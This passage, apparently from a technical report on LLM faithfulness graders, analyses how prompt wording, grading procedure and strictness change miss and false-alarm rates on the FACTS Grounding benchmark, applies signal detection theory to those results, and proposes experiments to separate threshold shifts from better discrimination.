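| Sentence list: label each sentence, then one verdict (implicit span-level) | 45 / 11 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 3 |
| One piece at a time (span-level) | 21 / 22 | 79 / 10 | 65 / 10 |
| SimpleQA template | 89 / 1 | 94 / 1 | 98 / 1 |

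GPT-4o missed 18% of the unsupported responses under one template and 98% under another. Its faithfulness scores for the same texts also varied widely. It accepted 54% of the responses with the strict template plus a second check, 75% with the strict template alone, and 98% when it gave one verdict on the whole response. The human raters accepted 85%.

With the plain entailment template, GPT-4o accepted 83% of the responses, the closest to the human figure among the three templates that label sentences in JSON. This was largely luck, because its 33 misses almost cancelled out its 40 false alarms. An average score that matches the human average is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

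### "Very strict" against plain entailment

The strict and plain templates come closest in the set to a test of wording alone. With both, the grader splits the response into sentences and labels each one as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, where "supported" means entailed by the document. The strict template adds instructions to be "very strict" and to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the document contains "straightforward, indisputable evidence" for it. It also includes the rule "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial."

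All three graders missed fewer unsupported responses with the strict template, and all three raised more false alarms. The size of the trade differed, which is easier to see in counts than in percentages:

| Grader | Fewer misses (of 62) | More false alarms (of 344) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 19 |

The strict wording seems worthwhile for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which caught two more unsupported responses for each extra false alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised two more false alarms for each extra unsupported response it caught, and it was already rejecting almost a third of the supported responses under the plain wording. Strict instructions seem to have been less useful for a grader that was already strict than for a lenient one, though this is based on only three graders.

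The counts are also small. GPT-4o's miss rates of 32% and 53% have 95% intervals of about 22–45% and 41–65%, which overlap slightly. GPT-4o graded the same responses with both templates, so the comparison is probably more reliable than one between two separate samples of this size. How much more reliable depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction, but Jacovi and colleagues report only totals. The difference is in the same direction for all three graders, which is some reassurance, although they all graded the same 62 responses.

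A more serious problem is that the templates differ in several ways besides strictness:

- The strict template requires the quoted evidence to "fully" entail the sentence, but lets the grader join several excerpts. Permission to join excerpts should, if anything, make the grader more lenient.
- Its worked example includes a sentence that the document simply does not address ("Bananas are cheaper than apples"), labelled unsupported. The plain template's example has a supported sentence, a contradicted one and a closing pleasantry, so it never shows the grader an unsupported claim.
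- The plain template asks for a near-miss excerpt whenever a sentence is unsupported. The strict one asks for no excerpt in that case.

Any of these could explain part of the difference. The extra example seems a plausible cause, because a claim the document doesn't address is the kind a lenient grader tends to accept.

Both templates accept whatever the document entails, so they do not contrast a literal criterion with an inference-aware one. A grader following either should accept "Over 200 people changed workplace" in the Leeds example. The templates differ on claims such as "The fire caused the closure". The strict template excludes this claim because the evidence is hardly indisputable, while the plain one leaves the decision to the grader's idea of entailment. The verdict on the Yorkshire claim depends on whether the location of Bradford is "truly trivial" knowledge. The comparison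 therefore shows the effect of demanding more certainty and using less outside knowledge, not the effect of rejecting all inference.

The benchmark would be a poor test of how graders handle conclusions that a reader must work out over several steps, because its responses probably contain few of them. Jacovi and colleagues told the people who wrote the requests to avoid mathematical or logical reasoning and interpretation of an author's intent, and they later removed requests that needed complex reasoning or expert knowledge. On a medical or legal task with many multi-step conclusions, the strict wording could easily cause more false alarms than it did here.

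### How the grader works through the response

Some of the largest differences in the first table are between templates that define support in the same way. The whole-response and sentence-list templates use identical wording to define a response as accurate if it holds up against the evidence, and inaccurate if the evidence contradicts it or cannot verify it. With the whole-response template, the grader thinks step by step and gives a verdict. With the sentence-list template, it must first write out every sentence with a label, then reject the response if any sentence is inaccurate.

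That change alone cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's misses from 73% to 45%, while its false alarms rose from 7% to 11%. The strict wording didn't reduce any grader's misses by as much. The effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o was much smaller, and both still missed 87% of the unsupported responses.

A third template has the grader check one piece of the response at a time and point to the evidence. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell further, to 21%, and its false alarm rate was 22%. Misses probably fell because a grader giving one overall verdict on a long answer can form a good general impression and overlook a single wrong detail. A team that wants fewer misses might therefore try changing the procedure before tightening the criterion.

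The double-check template shows the limits of this approach. It applies the strict template, then uses a second prompt to ask, yes or no, whether the excerpt that the grader quoted for each sentence entails that sentence. Compared with the strict template alone, it caught 9 more unsupported responses with GPT-4o but raised 76 more false alarms. The corresponding increases were 12 and 55 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 5 and 46 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

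The false alarms probably occur because the second prompt contains only the excerpt, not the document. Suppose a response says that the Leeds workers moved to Bradford, and the grader quotes "Its 240 workers moved to the Bradford site." The quotation is the right one, but on its own it does not show what "its" refers to, so a careful checker would have to answer no. The criterion at this stage is still entailment, but it is applied to one sentence instead of the whole document.

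No single template was best for every grader. Jacovi and colleagues chose templates by macro-F1, and the strict template scored highest for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, while the sentence list scored highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Graders given the same instructions also applied different standards. When both used the strict template on the benchmark's public examples, GPT-4o scored each of the nine tested models between 9 and 21 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

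### The revised prompt of December 2025

The second version of the benchmark kept the same requests and documents but replaced the graders and revised the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares the original prompt (v1) with the revised one (v2) on the same 320 human-labelled responses as before (252 supported, 68 unsupported). It reports precision (the share of accepted responses that humans labelled as supported) and recall (the share of supported responses that the grader accepted), but not the rates of false alarms or misses.

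With GPT-5 as the grader, the revised prompt lowered recall from 92.9% to 72.6% and raised precision from 82.7% to 89.3%. Both kinds of error follow from these figures:

| Step | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supported responses accepted = recall × 252 | 234 | 183 |
| False alarms = 252 − that number | 18 | 69 |
| False-alarm rate = false alarms / 252 | 7% | 27% |
| All responses accepted = supported responses accepted / precision | 283 | 205 |
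| Misses = all accepted − supported accepted | 49 | 22 |
| Miss rate = misses / 68 | 72% | 32% |

These rates are calculated from the published table, which does not report them. The counts also reproduce the table's accuracy figures. Accuracy fell from 79% to 72% because the revised prompt added 51 false alarms and removed only 27 misses.

With the revised prompt, GPT-5 had 27 fewer misses among the 68 responses. A drop that large would be very unlikely by chance, even if the prompt had flipped as many verdicts in both directions as the totals allow. The differences of 8 and 13 in the January comparison do not support the same conclusion.

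The same calculation for the Gemini graders shows that the revision did not affect every model in the same way:

| Grader | Misses, original → revised | False alarms, original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72% → 32% | 7% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% → 54% | 8% → 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, higher-scoring v1 row | 62% → 51% | 13% → 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower-scoring v1 row | 87% → 51% | 3% → 17% |
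| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85% → 82% | 1% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% → 90% | 10% → 5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice because the published table has two rows for it with the original prompt, and their results differ. One of the rows is probably mislabelled. The revised prompt made the model stricter whichever row is the baseline, but it is unclear whether it removed 7 misses or 24.

The prompt that made GPT-5 much stricter made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, and Flash missed nine in ten of the unsupported responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro became slightly stricter, but it raised 14 more false alarms and had only 2 fewer misses. A team that has tuned its instructions on one grader therefore can't assume they will have the same effect, or even an effect in the same direction, after it upgrades to another.

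The exact wording of the new prompt appears to be unpublished. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes it only as a "slightly modified version" of the original, and Google DeepMind's announcement of the new version, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), contains no prompt text. The first version's prompts are available both in the paper and as a file in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples*. The results for GPT-5 look like those of a stricter criterion, but they could equally come from a change in procedure, such as checking sentences one by one, which had large effects in January.

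The label "v1" is ambiguous because the first version of the benchmark used two different templates for its three graders. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 56% of unsupported responses in January with the template chosen for it, and 85% in December with the prompt labelled v1. GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 32% to 71%. Either the December responses contained subtler errors or the graders received a different template. Regardless, error rates on one test set don't reliably predict those on another.

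The revision also changed what the benchmark's scores mean. Human raters accepted 79% of the 320 responses, while GPT-5 accepted 88% with the original prompt and 64% with the revised one. On the full benchmark, the best score in the launch results was 84% in January and 74% in December, for the same requests. The two sets of results have no models in common, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the graders, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that newer models had become less faithful.

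### How errors on single sentences add up

Under the all-or-nothing rule of FACTS Grounding, a small rise in false alarms on single sentences can cause a large rise on whole responses. If a grader wrongly rejects a supported sentence with probability f, and its errors on different sentences are independent, then it wrongly rejects a fully supported response of n sentences with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

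If errors are independent, a 3% error rate per sentence gives a 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% chance of at least one error in ten sentences. The table gives the result for other rates and lengths.

| False alarms per sentence | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The formula can also be used to estimate per-sentence error rates from per-response rates. If the supported responses in the December test had ten sentences each, GPT-5's false-alarm rates of 7% and 27% would correspond to about 0.7% and 3.1% per sentence. The revised prompt could then have produced the whole increase by changing its verdict on only about one supported sentence in forty. The actual lengths are not published, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

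A grader's errors are not fully independent. One that wrongly rejects paraphrases will reject several sentences in a freely worded response and none in a response that copies the document. When errors cluster like this, fewer responses fail than if the errors were independent. In the extreme case, where a grader rejects either every sentence in a response or none, a 3% error rate per sentence is also 3% per response. The true rate per response should lie between 3% and 26%.

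Longer answers are also more likely to fail if a single flagged sentence fails the whole answer. If two models never add anything unsupported, but one writes 5 sentences per answer and the other writes 20, a grader with a 3% false-alarm rate per sentence would pass 86% of the first model's answers and 54% of the second's. Stricter instructions widen that gap, so a strict criterion can reward brevity while appearing to reward faithfulness.

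A 3% rate may be optimistic even now. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-labelled datasets in which graders check one claim at a time. On the largest of these, RAGTruth, the single model it calls Reader A wrongly rejected 7% of 15,102 supported claims and missed 21% of unsupported ones. The full checking system missed 9% of unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 15% of supported ones. Under an all-or-nothing rule, which fails a response if any of its claims is rejected, false-alarm rates of 7% and 15% would fail about half and about four-fifths of fully supported responses containing ten independent claims. These figures are hypothetical because *GauntletScore* grades individual claims and does not apply such a rule. They suggest that a system with good results on single claims could be unusable under one.

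Compounding has a less obvious effect on misses. Suppose a ten-sentence response contains one unsupported sentence. The grader misses the response only if it accepts that sentence and also accepts the other nine. If m is the probability that it accepts the unsupported sentence, the miss rate is

m × (1 − f)⁹

A grader can therefore lower its miss rate for whole responses without getting any better at finding unsupported sentences. With m at 50%, raising f from 0.7% to 3.1% cuts the miss rate from 47% to 38%. The grader is right to reject these additional responses but does so for the wrong reason, which labels for whole responses can't reveal.

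The supported responses give a rough estimate of how much of GPT-5's improvement could have come from mistaken rejections. GPT-5 correctly accepted 93% of them under the original prompt and 73% under the revised prompt. If mistaken rejections were equally common in the unsupported responses, they would have reduced the miss rate from 72% to about 72% × 73/93 ≈ 56%. The actual figure was 32%. Mistaken rejections might therefore explain about 16 of the 40 points, and the rest suggests that GPT-5 did reject more of the sentences that deserved it. This estimate doesn't show whether GPT-5 got better at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones or only became stricter.

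### Experiments with newer models

An experiment could settle how much the criterion itself matters by having a current grader judge the same claims several times under instructions that differ only in the clause on paraphrase or inference. No such experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026, but several studies from that year come close in different ways.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the amount of detail in the prompt for ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction, and the longest added detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and more examples. The models judged 600 answers to very difficult questions and were given the correct answer to each question, so the study tested matching against a reference answer rather than faithfulness to a document.

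Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail in the prompt barely affected it. But detailed prompts reduced the share of errors that were wrongly accepted answers by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models could change that share by up to 56.1 points, while reducing the models' reasoning effort made no difference.

The drop of 28.9 points amounts to roughly six verdicts for a typical judge, since it is measured as a share of errors and an accuracy of 96.5% leaves only about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. The accuracy figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the judges' own verdict as the correct label wherever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed. They resolved only the remaining 47 items by hand. As in the FACTS comparisons, the instructions affected which errors a grader made more than how often it was right, but they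 could make much less difference on this task because the right verdict is usually clear.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which tests graders that work from a checklist, reports a far larger effect. Its main test set has 24 correct and 48 flawed reports on weaknesses in test environments. Depending on what the checks required, between 1 and 23 of the 24 correct reports passed (about 4% to 96%). The checklist's format and the choice of grading model usually made a difference of only a few percentage points.

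This need not contradict Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that the model mattered most, because the studies varied the instructions by very different amounts. More detail about how to match an answer leaves the standard roughly unchanged, but a new checklist can change what counts as a good report. For instance, after seeing labelled examples, a model revised one set of machine-written checks to make advice on fixing the weaknesses optional. A grader instructed to require that advice would have rejected correct reports even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

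These figures do not measure the effect of a criterion for support, because optional advice concerns completeness. The same study also tests faithfulness on RAGTruth and SummEdits, a dataset of edited summaries. For these datasets, it compares a general list of ten checks with a version revised using labelled examples. The two checklists differ in too many ways to show the effect of a single clause.

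Other work on faithfulness keeps the criterion fixed and varies the grader. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) gave the same definitions of "supported" and "not supported" to Jev, the model that DeepEval can use, and to a frontier language model called Astra. On 45 claims from each of the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, balanced accuracy averaged about 73% for Jev and 74% for Astra at both low and high reasoning effort. Accuracy differed much more between datasets. Astra reached 88% on RAGTruth and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. Some datasets contributed fewer than ten unsupported claims, so the individual figures are very uncertain, but error rates clearly varied even though the definitions stayed the same.

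A proper test would also need to measure how much verdicts vary when the wording changes but the meaning does not. *JudgeSense* (2026) does this for 25 graders and 880 items. It compares each grader's consistency across paraphrased requests with its consistency when given the same request twice. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on one with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. A difference of a few points between a literal and an inference-aware instruction could therefore come from rewording alone. The differences of 13 to 21 points in misses between the strict and plain templates look too large for that, though the graders in that comparison were older models.

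Researchers could run the missing experiment by separating instructions that current prompts combine. The grader's prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of human faithfulness labels, calls the model a "strict faithfulness evaluator" and tells it to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim. The prompt allows paraphrase but not unsupported inferences, and it requires the answer "not faithful" when the grader is in doubt. An experimenter could first delete the instruction about doubt and leave the definition of support alone, which would change how sure the grader has to be. The experimenter could then restore that instruction and replace "trivially entailed" with "a conclusion that a reasonable reader would draw", which would change what counts as support.

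## Does stricter wording improve judgement or only move the threshold?

With the revised FACTS prompt, GPT-5 missed far fewer unsupported responses but also rejected far more supported ones. Signal detection theory can separate an improved ability to tell the two apart from a greater reluctance to accept any response. On the published figures, most of the change was greater reluctance.

### Discrimination and threshold

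Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how well radar operators and other observers pick out a weak signal from noise. Applied to a grader, the theory assumes that each text has a level of apparent support, expressed as a number. Supported texts have higher numbers on average than unsupported ones, but the two groups overlap. The grader accepts every text whose number is above a threshold.

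A grader can therefore improve by discriminating better, which means that the two groups overlap less. It can also move its threshold, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the numbers in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread (the equal-variance assumption), two acceptance rates are enough to calculate both quantities. Let H be the share of supported texts that the grader accepts and F the share of unsupported texts that it accepts. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − H and the miss rate is F. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and the threshold c are

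d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. A d′ of 0 means that the grader can't tell the groups apart. A negative c means that it leans towards accepting, and a positive c that it leans towards rejecting. Three invented graders show the difference:

| Grader | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
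| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| The same grader with a stricter threshold | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A better grader | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

The stricter threshold cuts misses from 50% to 16%, as the better grader does, but raises false alarms from 16% to 50%. On a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported texts, the graders with the original and stricter thresholds are both right 67% of the time.

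Researchers usually call c the "criterion", but this report uses that word for the rule in the grader's instructions. In signal detection theory, a "false alarm" is normally a wrong "yes", but here a faithfulness grader's wrong "yes" is a miss.

In theory, an instruction that only makes a model readier to give one answer should change c but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on models that judged whether texts were AI-written. The researchers told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which doesn't help a model recognise one. Across 72 comparisons, c moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ moved by 0.14 in no consistent direction. In 24 of the comparisons, c didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The prediction held approximately, so small changes in d′ are weak evidence of better judgement.

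### GPT-5 with the revised prompt

The next table applies the formulas to the counts for GPT-5 worked out earlier from *The FACTS Leaderboard*. d′ and c are calculated here assuming equal variance and do not appear in the paper.

| Prompt | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.9% | 72.1% | 1.47 | 0.58 | 0.88 | −1.02 |
| Revised | 72.6% | 32.4% | 0.60 | −0.46 | 1.06 | −0.07 |

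The threshold moved by 0.95 and discrimination (d′) rose by 0.18. If d′ had stayed at 0.88 and only the threshold had moved, GPT-5 would have missed about 36% of the unsupported responses and raised false alarms on about 30% of the supported ones. The observed rates were 32% and 27%. Misses fell by 40 percentage points in total, and a stricter threshold alone could account for about 36 of them.

The small gain in discrimination may not be real. With only 68 unsupported responses, the standard error of the change in d′ is about 0.27, larger than the change itself. For the change in c it is about 0.13, so the threshold clearly moved. (These figures treat the two sets of verdicts as independent, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.)

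The equal-variance assumption is another reason for caution. If apparent support varied about 20% more among supported responses than among unsupported ones, a change in threshold alone would produce the same four rates. Equal variance is doubtful for whole responses because some unsupported responses contain a glaring invention and others one subtle slip, and a long response gives a grader more chances to find fault than a short one.

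For the Gemini graders, the revised prompt had mixed effects on discrimination:

| Grader | d′, original → revised | c, original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, higher-scoring original row | 0.84 → 0.93 | −0.72 → −0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.02 → 0.86 | −0.93 → −0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.21 → 0.57 | −1.65 → −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 → 0.36 | −0.86 → −1.45 |

None of these changes in d′ is clearly larger than sampling error, and together they don't suggest that the new wording generally helped graders tell supported from unsupported responses.

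Gemini 1.5 Pro has a higher d′ with the original prompt than GPT-5 has with either prompt, although its balanced accuracy was only 57%. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted nearly everything. In principle, a stricter threshold could have made it a good grader. But this d′ estimate depends heavily on its three false alarms. With six, d′ would have been 0.93 instead of 1.21. d′ is too unstable to rank graders that almost always give the same verdict.

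### The strict and plain templates

The January comparison by Jacovi and colleagues is more favourable to strict wording. The same calculation for their plain entailment template and their "very strict" one gives:

| Grader | d′, plain → strict | c, plain → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 → 0.79 | −0.21 → 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.24 → 1.46 | −1.12 → −0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 1.11 → 1.41 | −0.64 → −0.24 |

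All three graders became stricter and discriminated somewhat better. Each gain in d′ is only about the size of its standard error (0.25 to 0.28), and the graders' agreement adds little evidence because they judged the same responses. Unequal variance is a less convincing explanation here than it was for GPT-5, because a change in threshold alone would produce these figures only if apparent support varied two to three times as much among supported responses as among unsupported ones.

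Some real improvement is therefore plausible, but the extra worked example in the strict template may have caused it, not the word "strict".

Changing the grading procedure had a larger effect than changing the wording on at least one grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a d′ of 0.90 when it gave a single verdict on the whole response, 1.33 when it first labelled every sentence, and 1.57 when it checked one piece at a time. The total gain of 0.67 is more than twice its standard error. The other two graders did not improve at every step. In the same order, the values were 0.75, 0.72 and 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.08, 1.05 and 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding a second check to the strict template lowered d′ for all three graders.

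### Prompt detail and personas in other tasks

The studies in this part test whether graders accept correct answers, not whether texts are faithful to a source. They are still useful because they cover newer or more varied models and far more verdicts.

In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, detailed prompts cut leniency, their name for the share of errors that are wrong acceptances, from 81.3% to 52.4%. Leniency can fall because the grader accepts fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more correct ones. The published error totals show which of these happened. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts for all ten models together (12,000 verdicts per prompt) and for six of them separately (1,200 each):

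| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 330 → 249 | 76 → 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 → 18 | 7 → 18 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 → 4 | 9 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 → 30 | 12 → 10 |

With the stricter wording, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss 120b accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, much as one would expect from a stricter threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed in leniency but made slightly fewer errors. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each rejected about 50 more correct answers without catching any more wrong ones, which a change in threshold can't easily explain.

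A change in the standard can explain the additional rejections of "correct" answers. Under the longest prompt, the grader must check that the reasoning is sound and fail a response with a critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. A grader that follows this rule will reject some answers that a grader with the short prompt accepts. The study counts these rejections as errors if most of the other graders accepted the answers, because most of its labels came from the graders' own votes. Of the 150 additional rejections, 125 were of items labelled by vote.

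On the 47 items that the researchers labelled by hand, wrong acceptances fell from 297 to 229 with the longest prompt, while wrong rejections rose from 62 to 87. Accuracy on these items rose from 62% to 66%, but the effect of prompt detail on accuracy was not statistically significant. The overall finding that leniency fell while accuracy hardly changed may therefore partly reflect how the researchers made the labels.

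In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small open models to check solutions against reference answers, collecting 64,824 verdicts for each combination of model and settings. They gave some of the models one of six personas, including a strict and a lenient one. Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.2 points of accuracy with the lenient persona when it had to answer at once, and Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points with the strict persona when it reasoned first. The best graders' accuracy hardly changed when they answered at once, varying across the six personas by 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 points for Phi-4.

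Large losses of accuracy could come from a badly placed threshold or from poorer discrimination, and accuracy alone can't separate the two. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a weak grader told to be lenient starts grading whether the attempt is reasonable, which would be a change in the criterion. When Qwen3-4B answered at once, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points with the strict persona and 2.2 points with the lenient one, so its gains can't depend on the direction of the instruction. The stability of the best models might be reassuring, but it also suggests that users can't always change the threshold by asking.

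### The "dark current" experiment

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to show that strict wording affects only the threshold. The paper uses "dark current" to mean a grader's tendency to prefer one of two answers when neither is better, for example when both are blank.

The graders compared two answers and either picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers built the answers from checklists, so they knew how many required elements one answer had that the other lacked. They then used a stricter prompt to instruct one grader, Qwen2.5-32B, to declare a tie whenever the answers differed only in surface features such as wording or style.

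| Difference between the answers | Picks a winner, normal prompt | Picks a winner, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (wording only) | 26% | 0% |
| One required element | 94% | 50% |
| Five required elements | 100% | 100% |

The strict prompt removed every false preference between equally good answers, but the grader also missed half of the smallest real differences, calling them ties. When the answers differed in content, the grader never picked the worse one under either prompt.

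The June 2026 version of the paper concludes that "prompting moves the criterion, not the resolution", where "resolution" is roughly what this report calls discrimination. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. If picking a winner counts as detecting a difference, the normal prompt gives a d′ of about 2.2 for differences of one element. Under the strict prompt, the observed rate of false preferences is zero, so d′ has no finite value. The upper limit of the 95% interval for that rate is 3.1%, which would give a d′ of about 1.9. The data are therefore compatible with a small loss of discrimination, no change or a large gain. A later revision drops the claim and says that supporting it would require an equivalence test. The experiment also covers only one open model and ten tasks with artificial answers.

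Two studies outside grading support the same conclusion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) calculated d′ and c for models that must refuse unsafe requests, and found that system prompts moved the threshold more than they changed discrimination. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studied models that decide whether to act. Adjusting a model's internal activations, and then training the model to imitate the adjusted version, moved the threshold with no significant change in discrimination. Training on the correct labels moved the threshold and improved discrimination. Discrimination may improve mainly when a model receives information about which cases belong in which group, and an instruction to be strict contains no such information.

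### Do graders apply the rubric they are given?

Any benefit from a better rule depends on the grader following it. The strict prompt in the dark-current experiment told the grader to declare a tie only if the differences were superficial. Qwen2.5-32B still declared ties in half of the cases where one answer contained a required element that the other lacked. It seems to have treated a specific rule as a general request for caution. Similarly, a faithfulness grader told to reject outside knowledge could start rejecting ordinary deductions too.

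*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely graders followed a rubric when comparing chatbot answers. Each grader scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers used regression to test how well the five scores predicted that verdict. The scores left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched on, rising to about 90% with it off.

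These figures probably overstate how often graders ignored the rubric. Graders were told to consider how much each of the five qualities mattered for the question at hand, so a grader that followed the instructions could weight the scores differently each time. A regression with fixed weights would leave that variation unexplained. Separately, scores for most pairs of qualities had correlations above 0.93, which suggests that the graders based all five scores on one general impression.

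The models are old, and a faithfulness grader usually has a single criterion, so the percentages don't apply to faithfulness grading. Researchers could still use the method by having a grader report separately whether a claim needs a deduction, an outside fact or a guess, and then checking whether its verdicts follow from those reports under the rule in its instructions.

### How an exact definition could improve discrimination

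An exact definition can do more than move a threshold, for two reasons.

The first is consistency. If "supported" is vague, a grader may apply a literal standard to one claim and an inference-aware standard to the next. Its threshold then varies from claim to claim, and this variation blurs the difference between the groups. If the threshold varies with standard deviation s, in the same units as d′, the measured value is

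measured d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

A grader with a true d′ of 1.5 and s = 1 would have a measured d′ of 1.06. A definition that halved s would raise the measured value to 1.34, even though the grader read the source no better.

A definition can also change the order in which claims seem supported. Suppose human labels accept deductions from the source but reject anything that needs outside facts. A grader with vague instructions might find "They moved within Yorkshire" more convincing than "Over 200 people changed workplace", because the geography is obvious and the deduction takes some thought. Suppose a test set has 80 supported paraphrases, 20 supported deductions like the one about the 200 people, 20 unsupported claims like the one about Yorkshire, and 80 inventions. If the grader accepts only the paraphrases, it raises 20 false alarms. If it accepts everything except the inventions, it has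 20 misses. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, but a rule that allows deduction and forbids outside facts could, if the grader followed it.

This argument seems right in principle, and it explains why "be strict" and "reject claims that need outside facts" are different kinds of instruction, but there is little direct evidence for it. The strict FACTS template contains both kinds, and discrimination rose somewhat with it, but nobody has tested the two separately. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, changing the definition generally brought graders closer to human labels, and a test of prompt structure suggested that layout was not the reason. A rubric written for a particular question might also improve discrimination, because it adds information about that question. Either gain requires the definition to match the one used to produce the labels, and an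 exact definition of a different standard would lower the measured d′.

### An experiment to separate the two effects

A direct test would vary the definition and the required certainty independently. One grader would judge the same claims under four instructions:

| | Accept if support is likely | Accept only if support is certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague definition:** "supported by the source" | A | B |
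| **Exact definition:** deductions count, outside facts do not | C | D |

If strictness only moves the threshold, A and B should discriminate equally well, and so should C and D. If an exact definition helps, C and D should discriminate better than A and B. The gain should be largest on deductions and claims that need outside facts, because those are the cases the definition settles. The human labels would have to follow the exact definition throughout. Testing several rewordings of each instruction would show how much of any difference came from phrasing alone.

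The grader should give each claim a score from 0 to 100 as well as a verdict. Researchers could then calculate H and F at every cut-off and plot them as a curve. A change in threshold moves a grader along its curve, while better discrimination raises the whole curve. This comparison does not require the equal-variance assumption.

A second approach, borrowed from *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, is to vary the strength of the evidence in small steps. For the claim "The fire caused the closure", the sources could say that the Leeds plant closed two months after a fire, the day after a fire, or because of a fire. Researchers would plot how often the grader accepts the claim at each strength. A steeper curve means better discrimination, and the threshold is the strength of evidence at which the grader accepts the claim half the time.

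To conclude that discrimination did not change, the researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. With a limit of 0.2 in d′ and error rates near 30%, they would need roughly 1,500 supported and 1,500 unsupported claims for an 80% chance of passing the test if the true difference is zero. Using the same claims under every instruction would probably reduce that number. The two FACTS comparisons had 62 and 68 unsupported responses.

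## Which kinds of claim do graders wrongly reject or wrongly accept?

Almost any criterion accepts a copy of the source and rejects a flat contradiction, so the choice of criterion matters for the claims in between. The table shows six types of these claims, with invented examples. Its entries are based on the assumption that human labels follow what a reasonable reader would conclude, so a literal criterion mostly risks false alarms and an inference-aware one mostly risks misses.

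| Type | Source | Claim | Risk with a literal criterion | Risk with an inference-aware criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or paraphrase | Sales fell sharply | Revenue dropped steeply | False alarm, if the rule requires the source's words | Miss, if "sales" meant units sold |
| Rounding or arithmetic | 15 of the 60 patients relapsed | A quarter of the patients relapsed | False alarm | Miss, if "almost a third" also passes |
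| Combined facts | Members enter free. (Two pages later) Ana is a member | Ana enters free | False alarm | Miss, if the two pages are about different clubs |
| Cause read into a sequence | The minister resigned after the report came out | The report forced the minister out | False alarm | Miss, if the context suggests another reason |
| Implied attitude | "Oh great, another meeting" | The speaker is annoyed | False alarm, or a miss if the claim is "The speaker is pleased" | Miss, if the grader reads in a feeling that the speaker did not convey |
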